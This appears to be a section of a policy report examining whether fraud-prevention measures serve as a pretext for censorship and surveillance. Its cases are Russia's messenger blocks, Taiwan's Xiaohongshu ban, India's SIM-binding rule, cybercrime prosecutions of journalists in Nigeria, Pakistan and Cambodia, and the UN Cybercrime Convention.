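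The Record's *Russia curbs WhatsApp, Telegram calls to counter cybercrime* reports that calls on the two apps could return if the companies obeyed Russian law, which included giving police the information they request about mass fraud and planned terrorist attacks. WhatsApp replied that Russia wanted to push people towards less secure services that the government could monitor.

The restrictions soon went beyond calls. In October 2025 telecoms operators stopped new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025). WhatsApp then had about 97 million users and Telegram about 90 million, in a country of 143 million. In December Russia blocked Apple's FaceTime and threatened to block WhatsApp completely, again citing terrorism and fraud (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Russian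 regulator warns it could fully block WhatsApp*, 2025). The full block began at the end of the year, according to Kolomychenko's *Russia's Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue* (2026).

Telegram followed in 2026, and in the week of 9 March its traffic on one operator's Moscow network fell by 85% (www1.ru, *SMS traffic in Moscow increased by 15%, voice calls by 80%*, 2026). By June, WhatsApp's Russian audience was down 43% and Telegram's 49% (Antipov, *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*, 2026). Many of the remaining users relied on VPNs, which hide where a connection is going, or kept several phones (Ynetnews, *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones*, 2026).

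In July the South Korean app KakaoTalk and the Turkish app BiP, which Russians had adopted as substitutes for Telegram, also began to fail. InternetUA's *У Росії блокують месенджери, що стали альтернативою Telegram* (2026) cites a Ukrainian government centre that blames Russian regulators. The centre is not a neutral source, since Ukraine is at war with Russia, but the Russian authorities did not cite fraud or give any other explanation.

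### Where the scam calls came from

The Russian central bank's figures do not fit well with the explanation that Roskomnadzor, the regulator, gave in August 2025, that nearly all fraudulent calls had moved to foreign messengers (The Moscow Times, 2025). In 2024, the last full year before the limits, phone calls accounted for 45.6% of fraud cases and messaging apps for 15%, The Record reports.

The claim had some basis. In 2023 the digital development minister said that scammers used WhatsApp 70–80% of the time, according to www1.ru's *WhatsApp Replaced Mobile Communication for Scammers* (2023). Central bank figures relayed by BSBank (2024), a Russian bank, show that messengers' share of attacks rose from 12% in 2022 to 22.5% in 2023. Scammers had a reason to switch to the apps, which do not filter suspicious calls as mobile operators do. Some victims may also have described a WhatsApp call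 as a phone call, which would understate the apps' share. But "nearly all" would be accurate only if the true share were several times the central bank's figure.

If the apps had been the main problem, limiting calls on them should have reduced fraud noticeably. According to www1.ru (2025), Lipov claimed that it did so immediately, and that scammers who went back to the phone network could no longer use fake numbers there. President Putin announced at the end of 2025 that losses from phone fraud had fallen by 33%.

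Other Russian sources disagreed. Kolomychenko reports that the mobile operator MTS counted 30% more scam calls in 2025, and that the state-owned Sberbank expected thefts to grow by over 20%, to as much as 360 billion roubles. The central bank uses a much narrower measure, but its total also rose, by 6.4% to 29.3 billion roubles, according to its *Measures to counter cyber fraud* (2026). These full-year figures include seven months before the limits, so they could hide an improvement in the autumn. The Bank of Russia's *Who is most vulnerable to cyber fraud* (2026), based on a survey of nearly 460,000 people, still found that phone calls were the main channel for fraud in 2025, but that 29% of people had encountered cyber fraud, five percentage points fewer than in 2024.

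The 2026 figures are better but mixed:

- Sberbank says that cases fell by 25–27% over 11 months, according to Kommersant's *«Сбер» фиксирует до 1,4 млн мошеннических звонков клиентам ежедневно* (2026). It still detects up to 1.4 million scam calls a day.
- The share of Russians who had met attempted phone fraud fell by 25 points to 63%, according to Vedomosti's *С начала года 63% россиян столкнулись с попытками телефонного мошенничества* (2026). The figure comes from the Popular Front, a pro-Kremlin movement.
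- Cases in which scammers talked people into sending money or revealing data fell by 44.8%, according to a central bank figure in RIA Novosti (2026), a state news agency.
- The amount stolen from individuals nevertheless rose in the third quarter, Kommersant reports, and attacks that rely on deceiving people reached their highest level in two and a half years.

Fraud in Russia has probably become less successful, but there is little evidence that the app restrictions are the reason. In September 2026 Sberbank's deputy chairman, Stanislav Kuznetsov, credited a fall in mobile scam calls to banks' detection systems, the blocking of fake numbers and criminal penalties for misusing SIM boxes, devices that feed internet calls into the mobile network. He did not mention the restrictions. Vesti (2026), a state broadcaster's news site, reports that he also said attacks had moved to messaging apps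 on a large scale. The two largest messaging apps had by then been restricted for a year, and the regulator had promised the opposite result.

### Narrower tools and the Max messenger

The measures Kuznetsov lists are also less restrictive, and Russia had most of them before August 2025. Its Antifraud system has checked calls for fake numbers since December 2022. It processes 400–600 million calls a day and blocks 1–2 million, at most half of one percent, so it hardly affects honest callers. Better data protection would have helped too. Kolomychenko describes scammers who frighten victims with passport and bank details from stolen databases. Data protection companies counted 592 such leaks in 2024, but Russia did not make stealing and publishing personal data a specific crime until May 2025.

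The Russian state had something to gain from restricting foreign apps because it was promoting its own, Max. Developed by the social media company VK, Max combines messaging with payments, government services and digital identity. Manufacturers have had to install it on new phones since September 2025. In July 2026 the main mobile operators stopped charging for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

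That month the European Union sanctioned Max's company and VK, saying the app was full of surveillance tools, according to CNews' *Мессенджер «Макс» попал под санкции «за шпионаж». VK тоже зацепило* (2026). The EU opposes the Russian government, but Russian law supports the concern. The Record notes that phone operators must store recordings of calls for six months and records of who called whom for three years, and must give the recordings to the security services on request. WhatsApp calls are end-to-end encrypted, so operators cannot record what people say, but when Russians switch to ordinary phone calls, their conversations become available to the state. Mediazona adds that a law passed in July 2025 makes it illegal merely to access "extremist" material, so ordinary users have more to fear from monitoring than before.

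Mobile operators also gained. They had pressed officials to restrict calls on the apps, and Meduza's *‘They’re just happy that something can be banned’* (2025) suggests that money was part of the reason. Voice traffic on their networks rose by as much as 25% after the limits.

The restrictions do little against AI-enabled fraud in particular. A cloned voice works just as well on the phone network, and the original limits did not cover text messages, where language models help scammers most. Kommersant (2026) describes scams that use a phone call to frighten the victim, a messenger to give instructions and an instant payment to take the money. A gang that loses one messenger can give the instructions through another. Kuznetsov's bank said in September 2026 that AI-enabled fraud was still growing, according to the news agency Prime (2026).

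Russian users have little chance of overturning the restrictions. They can go to court, but Russian courts rarely rule against the security services, and one has already banned WhatsApp's owner, Meta, as extremist. The European Court of Human Rights held in Podchasov v. Russia (2024) that an order requiring Telegram to help decrypt messages violated the right to privacy. However, it cannot hear complaints about restrictions imposed after September 2022, when Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention.

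### Taiwan's block of Xiaohongshu

On 4 December 2025, Taiwan's interior ministry ordered a one-year block on Xiaohongshu. It declared an "emergency event for fraud prevention" under Article 42 of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which the legislature had recently amended, according to *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance* (Chen, 2025). No judge approved the order in advance. The ministry told the organisation that manages Taiwan's internet addresses to stop translating Xiaohongshu's domain name into the numerical address that a phone needs to connect. About three million users can now reach the app only through a VPN or a foreign domain-name service, according to Verfassungsblog's *Taiwan's Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (2026).

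The ministry linked Xiaohongshu to more than 1,700 fraud cases since 2024, with losses of NT$247.68 million ($7.91 million), according to The Standard's *Taiwan to ban China's Xiaohongshu app for one year on fraud concerns* (2025). The ministry also said that the app had failed all 15 indicators in a cybersecurity test, and that investigators faced a legal vacuum because the company had not followed Taiwanese law.

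Critics immediately pointed out that Facebook had more scams, as TVBS News' *Taiwan blocks RedNote despite Facebook leading scams* (2025) reports. Facebook's larger user base weakens this objection. It has about 17 million users in Taiwan, nearly six times as many as Xiaohongshu, so it would have more cases even if both were equally risky. The government would have a stronger case if it compared cases per user.

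On 30 November 2026 the ministry extended the block indefinitely. Reports of fraud involving Xiaohongshu had fallen by 77.2% compared with the 11 months before the block, and losses had fallen from NT$125 million to NT$35 million, according to New Vision's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026). The ministry called the result "remarkable", but fraud on a platform will nearly always fall when most people cannot open it. The figures leave out fraud by scammers who moved to Facebook or Instagram, so they do not show that Taiwanese people lost less money overall. Even if the full NT$90 million drop was a real saving, it comes to about NT$30 (less than US$1) for each of the three million users.

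Taiwan's real concern may have been Chinese influence. China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles relations with Taiwan, called the ban political manipulation and accused Taiwan of double standards, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *The DPP authorities’ crude ban on Xiaohongshu*. China is poorly placed to make that accusation, since it blocks Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Its state media have also given Taiwan more reason to worry about influence. Global Times' *Why does Xiaohongshu, an app for pet videos and life tips* (2026) cites an expert who praises the app's ability to challenge the governing party's account of China among young Taiwanese.

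Taiwan's government says the block has nothing to do with its policy on China. A deputy head of its Mainland Affairs Council said in August 2026 that the main reason was the company's refusal to appoint a legal representative, which left police with nobody to contact about fraud, according to SETN (2026), a Taiwanese news site. This explanation is fairly convincing, because Taiwan did not block TikTok, which also has a Chinese parent company, in December 2025. But the motives were probably mixed, since the ministry itself cites national security failings and a government that worries about Chinese influence is unlikely to have ignored it here. National security can also justify restricting an app under human rights law, but a government that relies on it should state this so that a court can examine the evidence of influence instead of the fraud figures.

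Taiwan had fewer alternatives than Russia. Removing individual scam accounts requires the company's help, and fines have little effect on a company with no office or assets in Taiwan. The ministry could still have shown users a warning before they reached the app, or asked banks to check payments to its sellers. Police had described the app as a potential hotspot for shopping fraud, which does not depend on AI. The block removes one place where gangs could use AI-generated shops or sellers to find victims, but AI also makes it cheaper for them to start again elsewhere.

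The company could challenge the block in Taiwan's independent courts, but it has not answered the ministry's notices. The three million users are in a weaker position because the order was addressed to network operators, so users would probably first have to show that it violated their own rights. As of November 2026, the government had not published conditions for lifting the block, according to SETN.

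### India's SIM rule and the app it withdrew

India's telecoms department issued its SIM order on 28 November 2025 using cybersecurity rules made under the Telecommunications Act 2023, as Gupta and Gupta explain in *India's SIM-binding mandate*. The order is meant to stop gangs from buying Indian SIM cards, registering accounts with them and running the accounts from abroad. Many of these gangs run "digital arrest" scams, in which a fake police officer keeps a victim on a video call and demands money.

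Apps now usually check a phone number once, by sending a code. Under the new rule, they must keep checking that the registered SIM is active and in the device, and may suspend the account if the user removes it, according to Prokerala's *SIM-binding rule* (2026). Browser versions such as WhatsApp Web must log users out within six hours, according to heise online's *India forces WhatsApp and Telegram into permanent SIM binding*. Government statements conflict on when these sessions must end, according to EconoTimes' *India Sets Dec. 31, 2026, Deadline for Messaging App SIM Rules* (2026).

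India's rule seems more relevant to AI-enabled fraud than the Russian or Taiwanese measures. AI makes it easy for one gang to hold thousands of conversations, but each Indian account would need a live SIM in a real phone, which would make it more expensive to run many accounts at once. The live SIM would also give police the operator's location data and call records, which they lack when the SIM is inactive.

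But gangs can get around the rule by shipping Indian SIMs abroad and leaving them in phones there, although the operator would then see them roaming. They can also use foreign numbers, which the rule does not cover. An expert cited by heise online expects gangs to get SIMs with fake or borrowed identity documents, and says ten cards are enough for a hundred victims. The rule would therefore make fraud somewhat more expensive but probably not prevent much of it.

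SIM-binding would also cut off some honest users. *Mandatory SIM-binding*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, lists people who use a different SIM for mobile data and people who use WhatsApp on a tablet or a second phone over Wi-Fi. Travellers who swap in a local SIM abroad would also lose access. The rule would reduce privacy as well, because Indians must show identification to get a SIM, and a source who writes to a journalist would have to keep that traceable card in the phone. The rule does not weaken encryption, however, so the state still could not read the messages.

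The department could instead require a SIM check only for accounts that behave suspiciously, such as a new account with an Indian number that contacts hundreds of strangers from abroad. Apps could also show users which country an account operates from, as Singapore's rules suggest. Stricter checks on shops that sell SIMs would address the false documents directly.

The government issued the order without consulting the public. Mobile operators supported it, while an industry group for digital platforms complained of overreach (Telangana Today, *India’s new SIM-binding rule for WhatsApp and other apps*, 2025). In January 2026 several organisations, including the Delhi chapter of the Internet Society, asked the department to hold a consultation and delay the order (Internet Society, *Signature to Open Letter to DoT on SIM Binding Directive*, 2026). Companies originally had 90 days to comply,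 until late February 2026. The deadline is now 31 December, and in early December Kanchwala still expected it to apply (*SIM-Binding Rule From January 1*, 2026).

The department's other order lasted less than a week. It required phone makers to install Sanchar Saathi, a government app, on every new phone sold in India and to ensure that users could not disable it. The app lets people report suspicious calls, block stolen phones and check which SIMs are registered in their name. These functions are useful against fraud, but they work just as well for people who choose to download the app. Opposition politicians and privacy groups objected that a compulsory government app with access to call records could become a surveillance tool. On 3 December 2025 the government withdrew the requirement, saying it was unnecessary because so many people were downloading the app voluntarily.

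Neither order needed a judge's approval, but both could be challenged. Indians can ask a High Court or the Supreme Court to strike down a government order, and in 2017 the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a constitutional right that the state may limit only in a proportionate way. The app order would have been easy to challenge as disproportionate, because a voluntary version already existed.

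### Signs that fraud is a pretext

A government can sincerely want to stop fraud and still choose a bad measure, so a restriction's weak results do not prove that fraud was a pretext. The three cases differ more clearly in what the state wanted from the companies and how the restrictions developed.

| | Russia | Taiwan | India's SIM rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with fraud data | Central bank data pointed mainly to phone calls | Real cases, but more on Facebook | Covers the main messaging apps |
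| Condition for lifting it | Obeying Russian law, including data requests | Legal representative and security fixes, but no published test | None, since the rule is permanent |
| State-backed substitute | Max | None | None |
| Change over time | From calls to whole apps | From one year to indefinite | Postponed by about ten months |

The strongest sign that a government has motives beyond fighting fraud is that it promotes a substitute it can monitor. Russia restricted encrypted apps while making Max compulsory on new phones and helping make it free to use. Fraud prevention alone does not explain this combination, because scammers can use Max too. India's rule, by contrast, also applies to Indian messengers such as Arattai and JioChat, so it gives them no special advantage.

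It is almost as revealing when a government expands a restriction after claiming that it worked. Lipov said that limiting calls had worked at once and had affected only the function scammers needed most. If so, the fraud argument for blocking the rest of WhatsApp had weakened, yet Russia blocked the whole app a few months later. Taiwan also extended its block after announcing success, but the company had still not met the demands that led to the block.

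Bad data is a less reliable sign, because governments often act on incomplete figures, and Russia's regulator could point to a real shift towards WhatsApp in 2023. It is more suspicious when officials keep repeating a claim that their own central bank contradicts. A demand for information about terrorism or sabotage is also ambiguous, since most states want this from messaging companies. But Russia's wartime definition of those crimes is broad enough to cover many critics, so the demand is a stronger sign there.

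By these signs, fraud looks largely like a pretext in Russia, though the country has a severe fraud problem. India's SIM rule looks like a genuine but clumsy fraud measure, and the quick withdrawal of the app order shows that public protest could still change the policy. Taiwan is harder to judge. Its government could remove much of the doubt by publishing the exact conditions for lifting the block, starting with those on a legal representative, which it says was the main issue. If Xiaohongshu met them and the block stayed, that would be good evidence that fraud was not the main concern.

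## Cybercrime laws used against critics in Nigeria, Pakistan and Cambodia

Nigeria, Pakistan and Cambodia all have serious online fraud problems, as well as laws and police units to fight them. In Nigeria and Pakistan, those units also use the laws against journalists, who can be imprisoned on cybercrime charges. Cambodia mostly charges its critics under other laws, but its crackdown on scam centres has swept up trafficked workers and ordinary foreign residents.

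### Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act

Nigeria passed its Cybercrimes Act in 2015. The Act's stated objectives, as published by judy.legal, include preventing, detecting and punishing cybercrime and protecting computer systems. According to a Nigerian Communications Commission leaflet, the penalties for fraud include three years in prison for phishing and five for tampering with a cash machine to defraud. Critics of the Act rarely object to these provisions.

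Critics of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act object to section 24, on cyberstalking, which originally had two main parts. The first made it a crime to send a message that was "grossly offensive" or "menacing", or one that the sender knew to be false, in order to cause annoyance, insult or "needless anxiety". This offence carried up to three years in prison. The second part covers messages that bully, threaten or harass someone and put a person in fear of death, violence or bodily harm. The penalty is ten years in prison or a fine of at least 25 million naira ($18,430).

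In 2018 a Nigerian group challenged section 24 at the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which hears human rights complaints against member states. In *Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives v. Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2020), the court applied much the same tests as those under the international covenant. It accepted that section 24 had a legal basis and legitimate aims, but held that its heavy fines and prison terms were disproportionate. Nigeria had offered no argument on that point. The court ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend the section.

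The judges were too generous about the wording. They admitted that "gross offense" could be interpreted in different ways, but held that the section was clear enough for people to know what was illegal. It is hard to see how anyone could know in advance which messages cause "needless anxiety". The court also rejected the group's claim that the authorities had used the law to arrest nine of its associates, because the only evidence was a list of names and an opinion article.

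ECOWAS judges ruled against section 24 again in March 2022, in a case brought by the Nigerian campaign group SERAP, according to The Record's *ECOWAS Court orders Nigeria to amend Cybercrime Law*. But Nigeria's Court of Appeal had already upheld the first part of the section in *Okedara*, a case reported in 2019, and Nwafor (2024) notes in *Cyberstalking in Nigeria* that national courts do not have to follow the regional court. A journalist on trial in Abuja can therefore cite the two ECOWAS rulings but cannot rely on them.

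### What the 2024 amendment left in place

Nigeria amended the Act in February 2024, officially to insert words "inadvertently omitted" from the original (judy.legal, 2024). The amendment also narrowed the first part of section 24, which now covers only pornographic messages and knowingly false messages sent to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life. Nwafor calls this an improvement but says that "breakdown of law and order" is still vague.

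Global Voices' *How censorship is limiting digital development in Nigeria* (2025) describes these as the only messages that the revised section punishes, but that is true only of the first part. The amendment left the harassment offence unchanged, as the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group, points out in a statement published by allAfrica as *Nigeria Remands FIJ Founder Fisayo Soyombo As Reporter Daniel Ojukwu Remains Detained* (2026). The ECOWAS judges had accepted the wording of section 24 and objected to its penalties, but Nigeria changed some of the wording and kept the heaviest penalty.

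SERAP sued again in January 2025, arguing that the amended section is still vague and that the Act defines cyberstalking too broadly, as conduct that would make a reasonable person feel fear, according to Nairametrics' *SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act* (2025).

### The case against Daniel Ojukwu and Fisayo Soyombo

Daniel Ojukwu works for the Foundation for Investigative Journalism, a Nigerian news organisation. In late 2023 and early 2024 he reported that the office of a presidential adviser, Adejoke Orelope-Adefulire, had paid a restaurant 147 million naira to build classrooms. She complained to the police, who arrested him on 1 May 2024 and held him incommunicado in Lagos for four days, according to THISDAYLIVE's *Cybercrimes Act as Weapon Against Journalism* (2026). They then moved him to the National Cybercrime Centre in Abuja, the police unit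 that also investigates online fraud, and held him for another five days.

The case came to court in November 2026. Prosecutors first brought 12 counts, including criminal defamation, against Ojukwu and FIJ's founder, Fisayo Soyombo, according to allAfrica's *Nigerian Court Detains Journalist Daniel Ojukwu On Cybercrime Charges* (2026). They later cut these to five counts of cyberstalking, all under the harassment offence that the amendment did not change. Ojukwu faces all five, and Soyombo faces one, over an article that a different FIJ journalist wrote.

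To win, prosecutors must show that the articles put Orelope-Adefulire in fear of death, violence or bodily harm. Prosecutors may have evidence that is not yet public, but a report about a classroom contract would normally threaten an official's reputation rather than her safety. If such a report counts as harassment, most reporting on corruption would too.

Both men pleaded not guilty and are in Kuje prison. The judge said on 1 December that she does not "do bail, before hearing from the witnesses". Ojukwu collapsed during that hearing. Muiz Banire, who leads the prosecution, told CPJ that the law permits such cases and that the journalists could sue for damages if the court acquits them.

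Nigeria jailed another reporter, Stanley Ugagbe of the website Secret Reporters, in July 2026 for two months pending trial on cybercrime and defamation charges, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Jails Journalist for 2 Months Pending Trial Over Corruption Reporting* (2026). THISDAYLIVE links his arrest to a story alleging that a deputy governor of the central bank concealed a property in California.

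CPJ counts at least 25 journalists prosecuted under the Act before the February 2024 amendment, about three a year, and at least 15 detained or charged since, more than five a year. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the later one includes people who were detained but never charged, but they show that arrests continued after the amendment.

### Pakistan's false-news offence

Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) of 2016 also covers both fraud and speech. In January 2025 parliament made it an offence to intentionally spread information that one knows, or has reason to believe, is false and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, a year more than PECA's maximum for electronic fraud.

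The phrase "reason to believe" makes this offence broader than the first part of Nigeria's section 24, which applies only if the sender knows the message is false. A Pakistani reporter who trusted a source in good faith can still be charged if investigators think there were grounds for doubt.

| | Nigeria | Pakistan | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence used against journalists | Harassment that causes fear of death, violence or bodily harm | Spreading false information likely to cause fear or unrest | Incitement |
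| Law | Cybercrimes Act | PECA | Criminal Code |
| Maximum prison sentence | 10 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Maximum for fraud | 3 years for phishing | 2 years for electronic fraud | Life, under the new anti-scam law |

The table understates the penalties Nigerian fraudsters face, because a separate law on advance-fee fraud carries seven to 20 years. Sentence length also affects whether a case qualifies for foreign help as a serious crime under the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Nigeria's ten years is long enough, but Pakistan's three years is not.

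### One agency for scammers and journalists

The National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) enforces PECA, according to Journalism Pakistan's *What is the NCCIA and what powers does it have?*. In July 2025 the agency raided a call centre in Faisalabad and arrested 149 people, 71 of them foreigners, on suspicion of running investment scams.

It also pursues people for what they publish. Journalism Pakistan's *NCCIA again*, a review by a website that covers the country's media, found repeated investigations, summonses and arrests of journalists in 2026. Four cases from June to November give an idea of the range:

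- Razi Tahir allegedly posted false information on X. A court granted him eight days' bail, but he was arrested after a court cancelled it, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Journalist Razi Tahir arrested in PECA-linked case*.
- Sohrab Barkat spent ten days in custody over a YouTube video about Kashmir, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Journalist Sohrab Barkat released on bail*.
- Rehan Tariq went into NCCIA custody for six days over a podcast that allegedly hurt religious feelings and stoked sectarian tension, according to Journalism Pakistan's *Rehan Tariq remanded in PECA case*.
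- Shahid Maitla was arrested in Islamabad over a complaint reportedly filed in Quetta, hundreds of kilometres away. The authorities did not disclose the charges, according to Journalism Pakistan's *NCCIA arrests journalist Shahid Maitla in Islamabad*.

Some of these cases are weaker than others. Pakistan has a long history of sectarian killings, so its government has a good reason to act against real incitement. Four cases are also little evidence of how many journalists the agency leaves alone. But all four men went into custody before any court had decided whether they had broken the law, and the public did not know what Maitla was accused of.

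A case can do harm without a conviction. PECA investigators can seize a journalist's devices, according to Journalism Pakistan's *What happens when a journalist is charged under PECA?*. They need this power against scammers, whose phones hold scripts, victims' numbers and wallet addresses. But a reporter's phone holds the names of sources, so seizing it can expose people who have nothing to do with the case.

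Pakistani courts have sometimes granted bail and struck down laws. In April 2022 the Islamabad High Court struck down the part of PECA that made it a crime to harm someone's reputation. Parliament added the false-news offence less than three years later.

### Cambodia's claim to have ended the compounds

Cambodia's crackdown is much larger. In August 2026 Chhay Sinarith, the minister who heads its anti-scam commission, briefed foreign diplomats on the results. The commission then claimed the "complete eradication" of large-scale scam operations, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). Chhay Sinarith said the authorities had raided 624 sites and detained nearly 30,000 suspects since July 2025.

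Cambodian lawmakers also unanimously adopted a new law for these cases in March 2026, with sentences of up to life in prison. In June, three investigating judges ordered the detention of 19 Chinese and Vietnamese suspects charged under Article 5, which covers fraud by organised groups, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Phnom Penh Court Detains 19 Foreign Nationals in Transnational Cyber Fraud Crackdown* (2026).

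Outsiders doubt that the compounds are gone. Mark Taylor, who used to run an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, told the Associated Press that there were credible signs of significant scam operations and continued recruitment. Michael Brosowski of Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese group that helps trafficked people, was more positive, reporting that calls for help had fallen drastically but not stopped. His evidence is probably the better guide because it comes from captives rather than the government. Many compounds have probably closed, but some scamming continues.

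Some of Cambodia's scam industry has moved into ordinary buildings. In June police found 24 people and 691 mobile phones in a villa in a gated community in Phnom Penh, where a gang was selling fake investments to Malaysians.

The Cambodian government could settle part of the argument over its scam crackdown by publishing a full list of the sites it has raided, so that reporters could choose which ones to visit. It had not done so by late September, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). Instead, it took 79 journalists on a tour of former scam sites, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Hosts Media Tour of Dismantled Online Scam Hubs Near Vietnam Border* (2026).

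The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reports that the crackdown has led to hardly any arrests of the well-connected people whom the United States has linked to scams. In The Star's *‘The masterminds are abroad’* (2026), Cambodia's top anti-scam official blames organisers beyond the reach of local police and mentions "sophisticated technology" without singling out AI. But two of the people under American sanctions, Ly Yong Phat and Kok An, are Cambodian senators.

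### Who gets caught in the sweeps

In the first half of 2026, Cambodian officials inspected 28,512 premises, covering more than 100,000 people, and stopped another 44,000 in the street, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodian Authorities Clamp Down on Online Scams* (2026). They carried out the inspections under a sub-decree, a regulation the government can issue without parliament. They detained 20,926 scam suspects in the same period, or about one for every seven people checked. Some of those suspects came from separate raids, so the checks themselves found fewer suspects than that ratio suggests.

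Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Phnom Penh Smashes 101-Site Cyber-Scam Network, Nabs 24 Foreigners in Massive Crackdown* describes five days of raids in June on flats, guesthouses and hotels, in which officials checked 341 foreign residents. All 24 people in the headline were in one villa. There may have been immigration offences at some of the other 100 "suspected" sites, but the article describes no second fraud gang. Totals such as 624 raided sites may therefore include many places with no scam operation.

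### Forced workers as suspects

Police who raid a compound have to work out who was forced to be there, but Cambodia's figures suggest that they often do not. Chhay Sinarith said the authorities had "rescued and deported" 58,266 foreigners, a total that combines trafficking victims with people removed for immigration offences. Trafficked people may want to go home, but quick deportation gives them little chance to testify, claim compensation or explain why going home would be dangerous.

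Of the 20,926 suspects detained in the first half of 2026, police sent 2,637 to court, about one in eight. Another 1,666 went free after signing a promise not to repeat the offence. Anyone in that group who had been held captive had to accept blame for a crime without a trial. Most of the remaining suspects were still being processed.

The number of court cases may be low because police recognised that most of the detainees were low-level workers or captives and sensibly decided not to prosecute them. Or police may have deported captives and managers alike because this was quicker than investigating. Released workers told the UN human rights office about fines and immigration detention, which makes the second explanation plausible for at least some detainees. Cambodia could clarify this by publishing how many detainees it screened for trafficking and how many it recognised as victims.

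### Reporters and the citizenship law

Cambodia has also arrested journalists who exposed scam compounds, but not under its anti-scam law. Police arrested Mech Dara, the best-known of them, in September 2024. A court charged him with incitement over social media posts about a quarry, and he spent more than three weeks in jail. He was released on bail after apologising to the country's leaders. His supporters suspect that his reporting was the real reason for his arrest, which is plausible but unproven.

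In June 2026, Cambodia's Supreme Court upheld the sentences of two other journalists for allegedly revealing military secrets during the border clashes with Thailand, according to Asia Bulletin's *Cambodian court confirms jail for 2 journalists leaking army secrets*. That case did not involve fraud law either.

The crackdown could still affect reporters who photograph police. In June police arrested 16 people for monitoring and photographing officers to warn scam bosses, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Detains Over 1,300 in Massive Online Scam Crackdown* (2026). It is reasonable to punish people for warning a gang of a raid, but journalists also photograph raids, so courts should require proof that a suspect was working for the gang.

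The citizenship law is a more serious threat to critics. In August 2025 parliament allowed the government to revoke the citizenship of anyone, including people born Cambodian, who colludes with foreign countries against Cambodia's interests. A campaigner who gives American officials evidence for sanctions against a Cambodian senator could fit that description. Someone with no other nationality could become stateless. Cambodia revoked Chen Zhi's citizenship before handing him over, which showed how useful revocation can be to a government that wants to send someone abroad.

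### Are the fraud powers to blame?

A defender of cybercrime laws could reply that the fraud provisions are not to blame for these prosecutions. Nigerian prosecutors charged Ojukwu with harassment, not phishing. A government with vague speech offences and weak courts can jail critics with or without a law against scams. The remedy would be to repeal the speech offences and leave the fraud powers alone.

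The Nigerian case mostly supports this. Parliament could delete the harassment offence, or limit it to real threats of violence, without making scammers harder to prosecute. The courts are also at fault, since a prompt bail hearing would have done more for Ojukwu than either ECOWAS ruling has so far. But the reply leaves out the police. Officers took Ojukwu to the National Cybercrime Centre, and a unit staffed and equipped to trace scammers can trace a reporter just as easily.

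This objection is stronger in Pakistan, where one agency, the NCCIA, handles both fraud and speech cases and can seize devices in either. Repealing the false-news offence would remove the legal basis for some of the arrests, but religious and other speech charges would remain. Pakistan could take all speech cases away from the NCCIA, which would also give its investigators more time to pursue scam call centres.

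In Cambodia, the reply that speech laws are to blame is right about journalists but wrong about almost everyone else. The case against journalist Mech Dara depended on an incitement law unrelated to fraud. But the inspections, street checks and mass deportations are the anti-scam campaign itself, and changing speech law would not have helped a trafficked worker whom police made promise not to scam again.

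## The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Nigerian prosecutors can jail a journalist in Abuja without foreign help. They need another government to cooperate if the journalist writes from abroad or a foreign company holds the messages they want. The UN Convention against Cybercrime sets out when a government must help in such a case and when it may refuse. The same rules would apply when police in one country ask another for a scammer's data.

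### From Russia's proposal to the signing in Hanoi

Russia never joined the Budapest Convention of 2001. It objected in particular to a clause that lets police access data stored abroad if someone with the legal right to disclose the data agrees. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a drafting committee. The United States and the members of the EU voted against.

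In June 2021, Russia published its own draft, *United Nations Convention on Countering the Use of Information and Communications Technologies* (2021). Russia wanted a treaty against extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). Western governments took part in the talks partly to keep such speech offences out. They succeeded, and the resulting treaty covers hacking and fraud.

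At the last session, in August 2024, Iran called for votes to delete passages that protect human rights. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that all of these attempts failed. The proposal to delete the clause against suppressing human rights lost by 102 votes to 23, with Russia and India voting for deletion. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024.

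Governments agreed more easily about evidence. Walker and Oliveira say that the wish to collect and share electronic evidence drove the negotiations, and that many countries got the wide scope they wanted. An earlier United Nations draft had three bracketed options for which offences the evidence rules would cover: those in the treaty, serious crimes, or any crime. The final text uses the widest option for domestic police powers and a narrower one for cooperation between states.

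### Who has joined, and why the United States has not

By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed the treaty but only three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) expected the 40 ratifications to come fairly quickly. The UN's earlier treaties on organised crime and corruption took two to three years from signing to entry into force, so three ratifications in 13 months is a slow start.

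The signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as Britain, France and Australia. Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Nigeria also signed in Hanoi. According to later entries in the database, Germany and Canada signed in mid-2026, and India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway signed in September. Myanmar and Pakistan had not signed by the end of that month.
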